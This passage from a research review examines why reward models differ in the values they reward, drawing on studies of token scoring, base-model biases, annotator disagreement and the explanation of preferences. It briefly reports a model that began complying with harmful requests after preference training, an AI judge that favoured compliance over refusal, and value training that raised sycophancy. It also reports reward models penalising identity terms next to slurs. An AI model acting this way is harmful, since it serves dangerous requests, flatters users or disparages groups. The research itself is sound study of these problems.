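| SARM | Sparse features with fixed weights | Subtract weights, if the features still match |
| SparseRM | 256 directions combined by a small neural network | Change the inputs and compare the effects |
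| Value profile | A short text and the decoder that reads it | Compare the texts, using the same decoder |

SparseRM names the inputs to a computation that remains opaque. MRMBench's probes are further from the reward computation, since the reward model never uses them. The 2024 autoencoder analysis falls between the two because removing a feature tests its effect, but the features it found are only part of what produces the reward.

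Combining SARM's weighted sum with SparseRM's unchanged language model would be promising for comparing values. Two reward models built this way would share every feature, so the difference between their weights would describe exactly how their scores differ. The feature names would still need testing, and strongly correlated features would make the weights unstable. These reward models would probably also be less accurate, since SparseRM did about 2 points worse with feature strengths than with its selected directions, even though a neural network combined them.

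## Where do value differences between reward models come from?

Developers of reward models usually start from different language models, collect labels from different people and use different training methods. Any of these choices can produce a value difference.

### Scoring every one-word answer

A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model handles as one unit, and a model's vocabulary is its fixed list of tokens. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten open reward models by having each one score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma 2 scored about 256,000 tokens and those built on Meta's Llama 3 about 128,000, including emoji and scraps of code. Scoring every token is certain to find the one-token answers that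 each model rates highest and lowest.

The table shows some of the extremes for two reward models from one developer, who trained both on the same preference data.

| | Gemma-based model | Llama-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest | "LOVE", "felicity", "sonder", "Wonder", "HOPE" | "freedom", "LOVE", "LIFE", "CONNECTION", "imagination" |
| Among the lowest | "rape", "Hitler", "murderers", racial slurs | ".assertFalse", "homosexuals", "jihadists", scraps of code |

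The researchers suggest that the low scores arise because the first model was trained to be harmless and the second to be helpful. But both models learned from the same preferences, so the difference more likely comes from the language models they were built on.

The Llama-based model scored only one token lower than "homosexuals", and the Gemma-based one scored "blacks" near the bottom. Christian and colleagues think the models learned to penalise words like these in themselves because they appear mostly in rejected responses. They base this explanation on similar failures in hate-speech detectors and didn't trace the low scores to particular training examples.

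The scores also depend on the question. For questions about the "best" or "greatest" thing, most models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones. For questions about the "worst" thing, this pattern reversed on average, though only five of the ten models showed it clearly. The two rankings were not exact opposites, since "sonder", "depends" and "impossible" scored well as answers to both questions. More common words also tended to score higher, which the researchers suspect is a leftover from the base model's training to predict text.

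To compare the reward models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. The reward models scored more than 7,000 of these items. Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking. Ignoring ties, two models therefore agreed on about 78 percent of pairs, and a model and the website's users agreed on about 65 percent.

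"Unconditional love" came first for five models, "Sports bra" for one and the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach" for ArmoRM. People put "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320. "Black people" ranked about 203rd for people and 6,591st for the models. The website's users aren't a representative sample. They also saw pictures and answered a slightly different question ("Which do you rank higher?"), so some of the gap between people and models may come from the task.

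Single tokens can't show how a reward model trades one quality off against another within a response. They also lack context: a word about sex may be fine in a health lesson but a strange answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Reward models learn from whole responses, so a single word is an unusual input. Christian and colleagues searched for longer high-scoring answers by swapping tokens one at a time, and found similar themes in ungrammatical strings such as "Ultimate answer & undervalued: ** authentic Love.**". A chat model would be unlikely to write such strings, partly because training penalizes it for drifting from its starting point. The method is therefore better at suggesting differences between reward models than at predicting how they will affect a chat model.

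### Agency and communion

The contrast between "freedom" and "love" resembles the distinction in psychology between *agency*, the pursuit of individual goals, and *communion*, the forming and keeping of relationships. Agency words include "freedom", "success" and "ability", and communion words include "love", "family" and "friendship". In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) took lists of such words that psychologists had compiled and validated, and had the same ten reward models score the words as answers to 54 prompts. Half of the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

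Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did as answers to the positive prompts, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for the negative prompts, so they are unlikely to come from a general bias toward certain words, which would raise the rank of those words whatever the prompt. Differences for some other values did not reverse. Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher for both kinds of prompt, so those results are harder to interpret.

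The differences were of medium size (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). They are also relative, since both families had more communion words than agency words, on average, among their ten highest-scoring tokens (5 versus 0 for the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 versus 2.33 for the Llama-based ones).

To find the source, the researchers calculated each word's log probability in the chat models from which such reward models are trained. This is the logarithm of the probability that the model would give that word as the answer. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same split, and so did the versions of each trained only to predict text. The split therefore existed before any training on preferences.

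They also compared the two chat models directly with the implicit-reward formula from *Direct Preference Optimization*, treating Llama as if it were a retrained Gemma. The plain log ratio gives huge values to junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average probability:

score = ½ (p + q) (log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. If "Love" has a probability of 0.8 in Gemma and 0.4 in Llama, for example, its score is 0.6 × −0.69 = −0.42. A junk token with probabilities of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹² has a log ratio ten times as large, but its weighted score is practically zero.

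For the "greatest thing ever" prompt, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 shared tokens, and "Love" had the second-lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 chat model with a Gemma 2 chat model, across models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size. The pairings share models and all use one prompt, so they aren't 21 independent confirmations, but they make it unlikely that the result is an accident of one training run.

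### Can preference data remove the difference?

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. When they trained on about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed early on. It stabilised about a third of the way through training but did not close.

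With a second dataset, they varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. More data narrowed the gap, and the researchers estimate that mitigating it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. The choice of dataset made little difference. But when they added a reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which leaned towards communion even more than Gemma, its gap with both of the other models remained after 100,000 pairs, and on the Skywork data it didn't narrow at all.

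Both models in the table above belong to another group's family of Llama- and Gemma-based reward models, which still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings. The experiment with identical settings is limited because it trained only a small set of added parameters. Full training might close the gap sooner.

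### Why annotators disagree

Other differences start with the people who label the pairs. *Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang and colleagues, found that length was a common cause of disagreement and also measured other causes. In its samples from the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets, layout contributed to 20 and 32 percent of the divergent cases, respectively, aesthetic taste (in poems, for instance) to 14 and 22 percent, and unclear requests to 20 and 22 percent.

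In MultiPref, 20 percent of the divergent cases involved two refusals that differed in manner, for example in whether they corrected a prejudiced question. The HelpSteer2 sample had no such cases. MultiPref includes prompts from a harmlessness dataset, so what annotators disagree about depends on the prompts as well as on the annotators.

Suppose 100 annotators compare two replies to the short-story writer, and 60 prefer the frank one and 40 the kind one. Developers often keep only the majority label, which discards the other 40 votes. If another developer's pool splits 40 to 60, the label reverses, although only a fifth of the annotators differ. Training on all 100 labels should give the frank reply a probability of 0.6, which corresponds to a margin of 0.41 between the two scores. But a reward model would give the same margin to two nearly equal replies if everyone slightly preferred the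 first, so a single score can't show whether people are divided or nearly indifferent.

Real reward models did worse than this. Zhang and colleagues found that, even after training on every label, the models gave contested pairs margins similar to those for pairs on which annotators agreed. The researchers treated a small margin as a sign that a pair was contested, and the table shows the AUC for separating contested pairs from agreed ones this way (0.5 is guessing).

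| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |

The last row shows the researchers' alternative, which predicts a mean and a variance for each response. The variance represents how much people's opinions differ. A difference of less than 0.5 between two sampled rewards counts as a tie, and one of at least 1.5 counts as a strong preference. If two responses have equal means and independent rewards with a standard deviation of 0.2 each, the model predicts that 92 percent of annotators will call a tie. If the standard deviations are 1 instead, it predicts that 29 percent will have a strong preference, split evenly between the responses. The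 model detects contested pairs better than chance without losing accuracy, but its AUC of about 0.6 is still low.

Using AI judges instead of people doesn't solve the problem. A language model judge picked a winner in 73.8 percent of the MultiPref pairs where people disagreed and 73.1 percent of those where they agreed. When annotators were split between a response that complied and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant response 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. Labels from such a judge would favour compliance where people disagree.

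Later work tries to keep more of the information in the votes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains on the share of votes for each response, counting a tie as half a vote for each. However, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of chat models in production, found that reward models trained on conflicting labels still did well on pairs where several reviewers agreed. Disagreements between labels can therefore average out in training and leave a useful reward model, but a test on agreed pairs can't show whose preferences the model learned for pairs where reviewers disagreed.

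A ranking of chat models may not reveal a difference between groups of annotators. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), a benchmark's authors and recruited experts often disagreed about the same items, yet both groups' judgments produced the same ranking of six chat models. The study estimates an 86% chance that such disagreement would change a ranking of ten models. Outsiders can seldom check who the annotators were because, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022.

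### Predicting a change in values from the data

If we understood how training data shapes values, we could predict a dataset's effect on them before training. Most attempts to understand this concern chat models, which learn in two main stages. They first imitate example responses (supervised fine-tuning) and then learn from preferences.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models supported, opposed or stayed neutral on 11 topics during both stages of training. The first stage had a large effect. Training Llama 3 3B on real conversations with a chatbot raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, while training it on synthetic instructions left that share almost unchanged and made supportive answers more common.

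The researchers report that standard preference data then changed little, because the chosen and rejected responses usually expressed similar views, although support for action on climate change did rise by 27 points with one training method. The method mattered even more when they wrote 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. With the supportive responses marked as preferred, support on immigration rose by 53 points under direct preference optimization but didn't change under reinforcement learning with a reward model. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the lack of change to the penalty for drift, and a smaller penalty did allow larger changes. So a chat model may not learn a value that its reward model has learned.

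To predict the direction of such changes, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* represents each value as a direction v in the model's internal state, obtained from example responses. For preference data, the predicted change is

average over pairs of [state(chosen) − state(rejected)] · v,

and the values are then ranked by this number. For one stage of Olmo 3 7B's training, Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, report a correlation of 0.741 between predicted and actual changes. However, they found that most of the change came from the model refusing less. In the test they used, which is based on the scenarios of Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, the response that best expressed a value such as intellectual property rights was often a refusal. A method that detects only a shift in refusals could therefore appear to predict changes in many separate values.

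The post describes a new version of the test without refusals. Predictions still worked to some extent, but the values tended to move together along a general axis of safety. The method also failed on a harmlessness dataset. It predicted a safer model because the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones. But the chosen responses were much less safe than what the model would have written itself, and the model became less safe. A reward model should still learn to favor safer responses from these pairs, because it only has to score the chosen response above the rejected one.

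Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, asked how training on one value affects others. They trained four base models on each of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, using two methods, and tested the results on conflicts involving 66 values. If a model acts on a value in a share a of cases before training and a′ after it, the effect is

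(a′ − a) / (1 − a) for a rise, and (a′ − a) / a for a fall.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 0.5, because it closes half of the remaining gap, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as −0.5. The similarity of two values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with these effects, while the similarity of the model's internal states when it applied the values had a correlation of 0.45. No symmetric measure of similarity could have exceeded 0.89. A developer therefore can't rely on the names of values to predict side effects. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues) also warns that instilling certain values can make a model more sycophantic.

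Removing data and retraining is a stronger test than a correlation. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied a version of OLMo 2 7B that began complying with some harmful requests after preference training. The company traced the change to particular examples, and retraining without them significantly reduced the harmful compliance. This shows that those examples contributed to the change, but not why the examples that favoured refusal failed to prevent it. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* raises this problem about data attribution in general.

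### Weighing the explanations

There is experimental evidence that the base model, the data and the training procedure each matter. Changing only the base model produced the gap between agency and communion. In an experiment by Movva and colleagues, swapping only the labels on 1,000 pairs made a reward model choose safe responses far more often. Changing only the training algorithm changed whether a chat model adopted a position on immigration. These studies measured different outcomes, so we can't say which of the three has the largest effect overall.

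The evidence on annotators is more indirect. People clearly disagree, and preference datasets conflict, but datasets from different people usually also contain different prompts and responses. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites an experiment by Ali and colleagues in which the annotators' demographics, the rating scale and the handling of disagreement all affected the trained model's behaviour. Annotators' values can affect a reward model only through choices such as how to set the rating scale and handle disagreement, so a developer who pools the same people's votes differently may get a different model.

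The base model probably matters most for values that the preference data rarely covers. Many pairs contrast complying with refusing, so changing a thousand labels can shift how a reward model treats refusals. Few pairs are likely to contrast freedom with love, so a reward model can fit the data well and still keep its initial leaning. This would explain why tens of thousands of ordinary pairs narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma so slowly. To test the idea, researchers could write pairs that set agency against communion and see whether a few thousand of them close this gap and the one with Qwen.

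## How much of a preference can a description capture?

A description such as "A gives candour priority over warmth" may leave out much of what drives the model's choices, or it may name a value when the model responds to a surface feature that usually comes with it, such as a blunt opening sentence. Movva and colleagues found named features that recovered 67 percent of a reward model's gain over guessing. They allowed only 32 features per dataset, so a longer list might have recovered more.

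Omissions matter even more when we compare two models. Suppose two reward models give identical weights to every named quality, and these qualities account for 80 percent of the variance in each model's margins. The rest comes from unnamed qualities and is unrelated between the models. The correlation between their margins is then 0.8, so under the same bell curves as before, the models disagree on about 20 percent of pairs. Because their descriptions are identical, they explain none of these disagreements.

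### Programs, criteria and a trained model

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much a written list of criteria leaves out. They collected 2.8 million texts with 317 million human judgements and set up 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements come from what had already happened to each text, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or how many votes a joke received. About 16 million of them are individual decisions, and the rest are totals of votes and other engagement.

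For each task, they built three predictors of the outcome. The first uses only programs, which can check whether code passes its tests or how a story divides into paragraphs. The second adds a language model's scores for each text on written criteria, such as "no stumbles read aloud". The third, the full model, is a language model trained directly on the texts and their outcomes. In theory, each predictor should do at least as well as the one before, because words can describe anything a program computes, and any information in the criteria is also in the training data.

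The *articulability gap* is the difference in AUC between the full model and the predictor that uses programs and criteria. To compare tasks, Spangher and colleagues also calculate

articulable share = (AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5).

For votes on stories posted to Reddit, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Subtracting 0.5 from each gives an articulable share of 0.165/0.292, or 57 percent.

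### Could the search have missed important criteria?

A large gap would mean little if the researchers had simply overlooked good criteria. They used four existing discovery methods, then estimated the value of what was still missing with capture-recapture, a technique from ecology. If most of the species in an ecologist's latest sample are new, many others probably remain unseen. Let μ be the share of proposals in the last round of the search that no earlier round had produced, and G the AUC that the search added to the initial criteria. The undiscovered criteria should then add at most

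G × μ / (1 − μ).

For the stories, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.367, which gives 0.009. This is small compared with the gap of 0.127, so more searching of the same kind would hardly reduce the gap.

The formula assumes that a search finds the most valuable criteria first. Spangher and colleagues tested it by cutting searches short and comparing the bound with the gains that followed. They report in a footnote that the bound held at all 30 cut-off points, but their appendix lists at least nine failures, mostly in early rounds. They could calculate the bound for only ten tasks, and in four of these it was large enough to close the gap completely.

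They also checked whether poor scoring could explain the gap. Rewriting the prompts for each judge added at most 0.05 to the AUC, and switching judges changed it by at most 0.031. Irrelevant clues are a more serious concern. A story's posting time and place in the thread predict its votes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the full model does from the text. Accounting for timing reduced one estimate of the gap from 0.097 to 0.037, but comparing only stories with a similar place in the thread reduced it by about 30 percent.

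A stricter correction removed everything in the full model's scores that correlated with known irrelevant features. After this, the full model beat the criteria in only three of 13 tasks. Spangher and colleagues consider the correction too strict because it also removes real quality. For example, a story can be better partly because it is longer. The evidence for a gap is therefore strongest for story votes and paper citations, where the gap remained after the correction. The exact percentages for other tasks are less certain.

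Another experiment suggests that most of the gap for stories can be put into words. A language model described each story in 60 words without seeing the votes or the criteria. A predictor trained on about 77,000 of these descriptions reached 0.771, compared with 0.802 for one trained on the stories themselves, so the descriptions kept 77 percent of the full text's advantage over the criteria. But each description covers a single story, and the predictor still had to learn from the votes which kinds of story readers like. Someone comparing reward models wants that general rule in words, and the criteria supply only part of it.

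### Which preferences are hardest to state

| What the predictors had to predict | Programs | With criteria | Full model | Articulable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placement on a news homepage | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |
| Votes on programming answers | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 92% |
| A federal agency's response to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Votes on jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
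| Votes on mathematics answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Citations of research papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Votes on stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

Spangher and colleagues summarise the articulable share as at least 85 percent in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61 and 85 percent in humour, fiction and peer review, though individual tasks can fall outside these ranges, as the table shows. Humour is close to the first group, with a typical share of about 85 percent, and the researchers were surprised to find it highly articulable. Criteria such as misdirection predict votes on jokes quite well, but they are hard to turn into programs, which capture only about 30 percent of the predictable preference in the median humour task.

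Two annotators read texts that the full model rated highly and the criteria-based predictor didn't. These texts tended to be clear, surprising or novel. Novelty depends on what else people have written, so it is hard to judge from a single text. When the researchers gave the predictor information about how similar papers had fared, the gap between it and the full model on citations shrank by 46 percent. The same kind of information didn't help with jokes.

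The gap also tends to grow with the number of people behind an outcome (a rank correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). Expert selections were the easiest to articulate and crowd votes the hardest. In academia, for instance, the articulable share was 64 percent for prizes, 61 percent for acceptance and 58 percent for citations. This fits the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire by taking part in a group and can't fully state.

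Groups may also weigh the same criteria differently. Spangher and colleagues tried to predict which posts moderators would remove from four Reddit communities for longer writing. A single set of weights for all four had an AUC of 0.606, while separate weights for each community had AUCs between 0.696 and 0.837. Much of what had seemed impossible to put into words was disagreement between communities about how much each criterion matters. Separate weights didn't help in eight other tasks, so such disagreement can't explain every case where a description falls short. But a reward model trained on pooled labels from several groups could be hard to describe for the same reason.

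### What a written standard loses

Developers increasingly train chat models on written criteria, so it matters what happens to the part of a preference that those criteria don't capture. When the criteria and the full model disagreed about which of two papers would be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria.

In another experiment, Spangher and colleagues had three language models write 18 responses to each prompt and added human-written ones. On average, the full model's highest-scoring response ranked at about the 70th percentile by the criteria, but the criteria's highest-scoring response ranked only at about the 60th percentile by the full model. Selecting by the criteria therefore loses more rank under the full model than selecting by the full model loses under the criteria.

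For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria favoured a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue. The full model favoured a first-person account with no dialogue. Over thousands of generated stories, the criteria rewarded escalation and payoff, while the full model gave more weight to rhythm, subtext and ambiguity. The researchers didn't ask people which stories they preferred, or train a chat model on either standard. The experiment shows that the two rankings differ, but it doesn't measure how much such training would reduce quality.

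### From creative work to values

The researchers avoid calling the gap tacit knowledge. They inferred it by ruling out other explanations. They found all their criteria automatically or in existing rubrics, and an expert in a field might write better ones. Their data also don't separate preferences that a group shares but can't state from differences between individuals.

We can't assume the percentages apply to values. The outcomes mostly concern quality or popularity, and none of the tasks involves deciding when a chat model should refuse a request or put candour before warmth. Moderation comes closest because it enforces a community's norms. The criteria predicted removals well in some communities, with an AUC of 0.837 in one about books. But moderators often work from published rules, which probably makes their decisions easier to describe than most value judgements.

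The method should carry over to reward models better than the numbers do. A researcher could measure how many of a reward model's choices a list of criteria predicts. This would be cleaner than predicting votes, since a reward model gives the same text the same score each time and isn't affected by when someone posted it. To compare two models, the researcher could predict the gap between their margins instead, which would show directly how much of the difference the list leaves out.

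### A value or a surface habit?

An accurate description may name the wrong quality, as with the model that rewarded candour but seemed to prefer short replies. The problem is worst when two qualities always occur together. If every preferred reply in the training data is more candid and also has a bulleted list, a model that rewards only candour fits the data as well as one that rewards only lists. To find out which model we have, we need pairs in which the more candid reply has no list.

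*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used this design to test chat models. It took 11 values from moral philosophy and psychology, including justice, fidelity and tradition, and 20 pairs of surface features, such as formal and informal address. The chat model sees 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user who always prefers, for example, an option that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that pursues justice and uses informal language. It then has to predict whether the user would choose an option that avoids harm but uses informal language or one that pursues justice but uses formal language. The *deep value generalization rate* is the share of test questions on which the model picks the option with the value the user preferred earlier. Random answers would score 0.5.

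The nine models averaged 0.30, so they followed the surface feature 70 percent of the time. The table also shows the results when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, and when they explicitly told the models to generalise the value.

| Model | Standard prompt | Told to follow the value | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
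| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Larger models did slightly worse overall, and more examples made almost no difference. The rate varied more by value, from 0.51 for tradition to well below the average for fidelity and self-improvement. Step-by-step reasoning may have hurt performance because the models' explanations often mentioned the surface features.

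A low score with the standard prompt isn't clearly a mistake, because the examples support both predictions equally and someone who has chosen formal language 40 times in a row may care about it. Some of the "surface" features also have practical consequences, such as whether a legal tool adapts to its user. The explicit instruction removes most of this ambiguity, but the average score still rose only to 0.33. Models did well when the researchers told them which values the options expressed, so the difficulty seems to lie in inferring the value from the choices.

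People could match the options to their values and features 98 percent of the time. When they knew a user's values, they predicted the user's choice 91 percent of the time. But neither check required them to infer a value from examples, so we can't compare these figures with the models' 0.30.

The benchmark tests older chat models rather than reward models. The chat models read examples in a prompt, while a reward model adjusts its weights on thousands of pairs in which values and surface features are only partly linked. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe the perfect link in their benchmark as a worst case. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* is closer to reward model training, since it trains reward models on data where qualities are linked and tests them on pairs where those qualities conflict. The benchmark's result is still a warning for methods that use a language model to write descriptions,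 because that model could also name the wrong one of two linked qualities.

### Are preferences the right thing to describe?

Some critics object to using preferences to represent values at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call preference a "thin" concept because it only ranks two options, without including the reasons for the ranking. Values such as honesty, beauty and health are "thick" concepts that both describe and evaluate. People construct their preferences from such values and reasons, often when they face a choice. A model that learns only the resulting ranking may extend it to new cases in ways those people would reject. The Deep Value Benchmark tries to detect this.

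They also argue that some values have no common scale. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option without finding the two equally good. If the options were equally good, a slightly higher income in one country would be enough to make them choose it, but for many people it wouldn't be. A reward model can't represent this. When it gives two replies the same score, any small improvement it rewards in one of them will make that reply score higher.

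*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats the criticism and adds that current training methods treat preferences as uniform and fixed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that preferences recorded at one moment may misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments.

The best reply is to accept that preferences come from values and put the values into the model. A reward function can take judgements of honesty, helpfulness or beauty as its inputs and combine them, roughly as ArmoRM does with its 19 ratings. The preference then results from the values, and the weights show how the model trades one value off against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say there is much in favour of this approach. They also grant that people are often willing to trade their values off within a particular task, and that reward functions are useful because they are compact, whereas a long list of comparisons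 would give little guidance on new choices. *Constructive Alignment* points out that economists and decision theorists already have formal models of layered and changing preferences. A chat model also needs a way to choose between responses, because it has to send one even when none is best.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to this reply for two reasons. First, a value may be too complex to treat as a simple feature. Judging whether a paper is novel, for example, requires comparing it with everything already known in its field, and novelty was also one of the qualities that Spangher and colleagues' criteria did not capture well. Second, using a single score still means assuming that every conflict between values has an answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling human decisions in three steps: evaluate the options on each value separately, combine the evaluations where possible, and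 then decide. The second step can leave two options unranked, which a single score can't.

This criticism applies fully to the claim that a reward model represents what people value. It applies much less to a description of the reward model itself, because the model does rank every pair of responses and has no reasons beyond its computation. "A gives candour twice the weight of warmth" can be an exact description of model A even if the people who labelled its training data would say that candour and warmth can't be weighed against each other.

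## Do explanations help people see and correct the difference?

Even an exact description of a reward model is only useful if people can do something with it. A study can measure whether people like an explanation and whether it helps them predict the model's choices, tell two models apart, or correct a model that has learned the wrong thing. An explanation can help with one of these tasks and not another. Suppose a reader knows only that models A and B both reward candour and warmth, and assumes that each model gives the two qualities equal weight. Under the same bell curves as before, this reader would predict each model's choices correctly about 90 percent of the time, but would expect the models to agree on every pair when they disagree on about 20 percent.

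Most of the evidence comes from agents that play games, drive or move robot arms, and from models of individual people's tastes.

### Studies with game-playing and driving agents

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge et al., 2019), 124 people watched an agent in a simple strategy game choose which part of a map to attack. Reward bars showed how much of each type of reward, such as points for damaging an enemy fort, the agent predicted from each action. Saliency maps highlighted the parts of the game that most influenced those predictions. Each participant saw the bars, the maps, both or neither.

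After 14 decisions, only the participants who had seen both kinds of explanation described the agent's reasoning significantly better than those who had seen neither. Participants' accuracy at predicting the agent's next move depended on the situation and didn't improve over time. On three decisions, those with both explanations did worst and those with neither did best. The reward bars did reveal that the agent had wrongly learned to predict heavy penalties for harming its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight participants pointed out this flaw, and all eight had seen the bars.

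Explanations with more information can also be harder to use. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared many ways of explaining a reward function. Giving people the reward information directly worked well at every level of complexity, but people understood less and worked harder as the number of features grew. In complex settings, simplified versions of the reward lowered the workload. A list of 32 features may therefore be too much for a reader, even if every feature is named correctly.

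People don't always like the explanations that help them most. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) trained three agents to drive on a motorway, each with different rewards for speed, changing lanes and keeping right. Participants judged which of two rewards an agent gave priority to after seeing reward bars, videos of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, both, or, in the control group, neither. Among 115 people, the average share of correct answers was 45% with the bars, 42% with the videos, 64% with both and 31% with neither.

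In a second study, 49 people tried all three kinds of explanation. The combination again gave the best accuracy (0.63) and the videos gave the worst (0.40), but 53 percent of participants ranked the combination last and 57 percent ranked the videos first. The researchers suspect mental overload, and one participant called the combination too confusing. Participants also always saw the combination last, which may have affected the ranking. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) had similarly found that reward bars helped people judge agents' preferences without raising their ratings of the explanations. A study that measures only which explanations people prefer would miss such gains. For example, *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) asked 82 people which explanations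 they preferred, and they favoured detailed ones about the agent's overall strategy.

*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) measured three of the four outcomes in one experiment. The 121 participants learned about two agents with different rewards in a game about shooting a dragon. One agent took longer routes to keep penalties low, and the other finished quickly regardless of penalties. The explanations showed situations in which the agent would have acted differently. People who saw RACCER's explanations predicted the agents' actions correctly 76 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for people who saw an older method's explanations. They also rated the explanations more useful, detailed and complete.

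Participants became better at predicting each agent, but not at choosing between them. When they had to pick the right agent for a cheap or a fast finish, they succeeded 53 percent of the time with RACCER and 59 percent with the older method. The difference isn't significant, and both figures are close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

One possible reason is that participants studied the agents one after the other. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) put two agents in the same situations and looked for moments when they chose different actions. The program let each agent continue for a few steps, then showed people the cases where the outcomes differed most. People identified the better agent more often with these cases than with separate summaries of each agent. The cases were also at least as good as the summaries at conveying how the agents' behaviour differed. This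 result supports showing readers cases that distinguish the agents, but people who can tell which agent plays better may still not know what each one values.

### Turning a language model's reasons into named dimensions

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested readable preferences with a much larger group of people. Their method, weights to words, learns one person's preferences from a small number of choices. It represents each option as an embedding of 4,096 numbers. Twenty choices can't determine 4,096 weights, so the method first looks for a few directions in the embedding that correspond to reasons people might give.

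A language model finds the dimensions by reading 100 pairs of options and writing five reasons for choosing each side, 1,000 reasons in all. It merges these into about 50 themes, then condenses the themes into dimensions, each with a name and a description of its two ends. For moral dilemmas, "privacy" runs from actions that involve public exposure to actions that preserve personal boundaries. The researchers kept ten dimensions for the dilemmas, including moral integrity, social harmony and efficiency, and ten for films, including emotional depth, humour and suspense.

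The language model then compares pairs of options on each dimension, and a Bradley-Terry model turns its verdicts into a score s for every option. Finally, a regression finds the direction v that best reproduces the scores from the embeddings φ, by minimising

sum over options of (s − v · φ)² + α|v|²,

where α discourages large values of v. A person's preferences now need only ten weights, θ₁ to θ₁₀:

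P(first chosen) = σ(θ₁u₁ + … + θ₁₀u₁₀),

where σ is the Bradley-Terry curve and each u is the difference between the two options along one of the ten directions. This is the same kind of model as A and B, with ten qualities instead of two.

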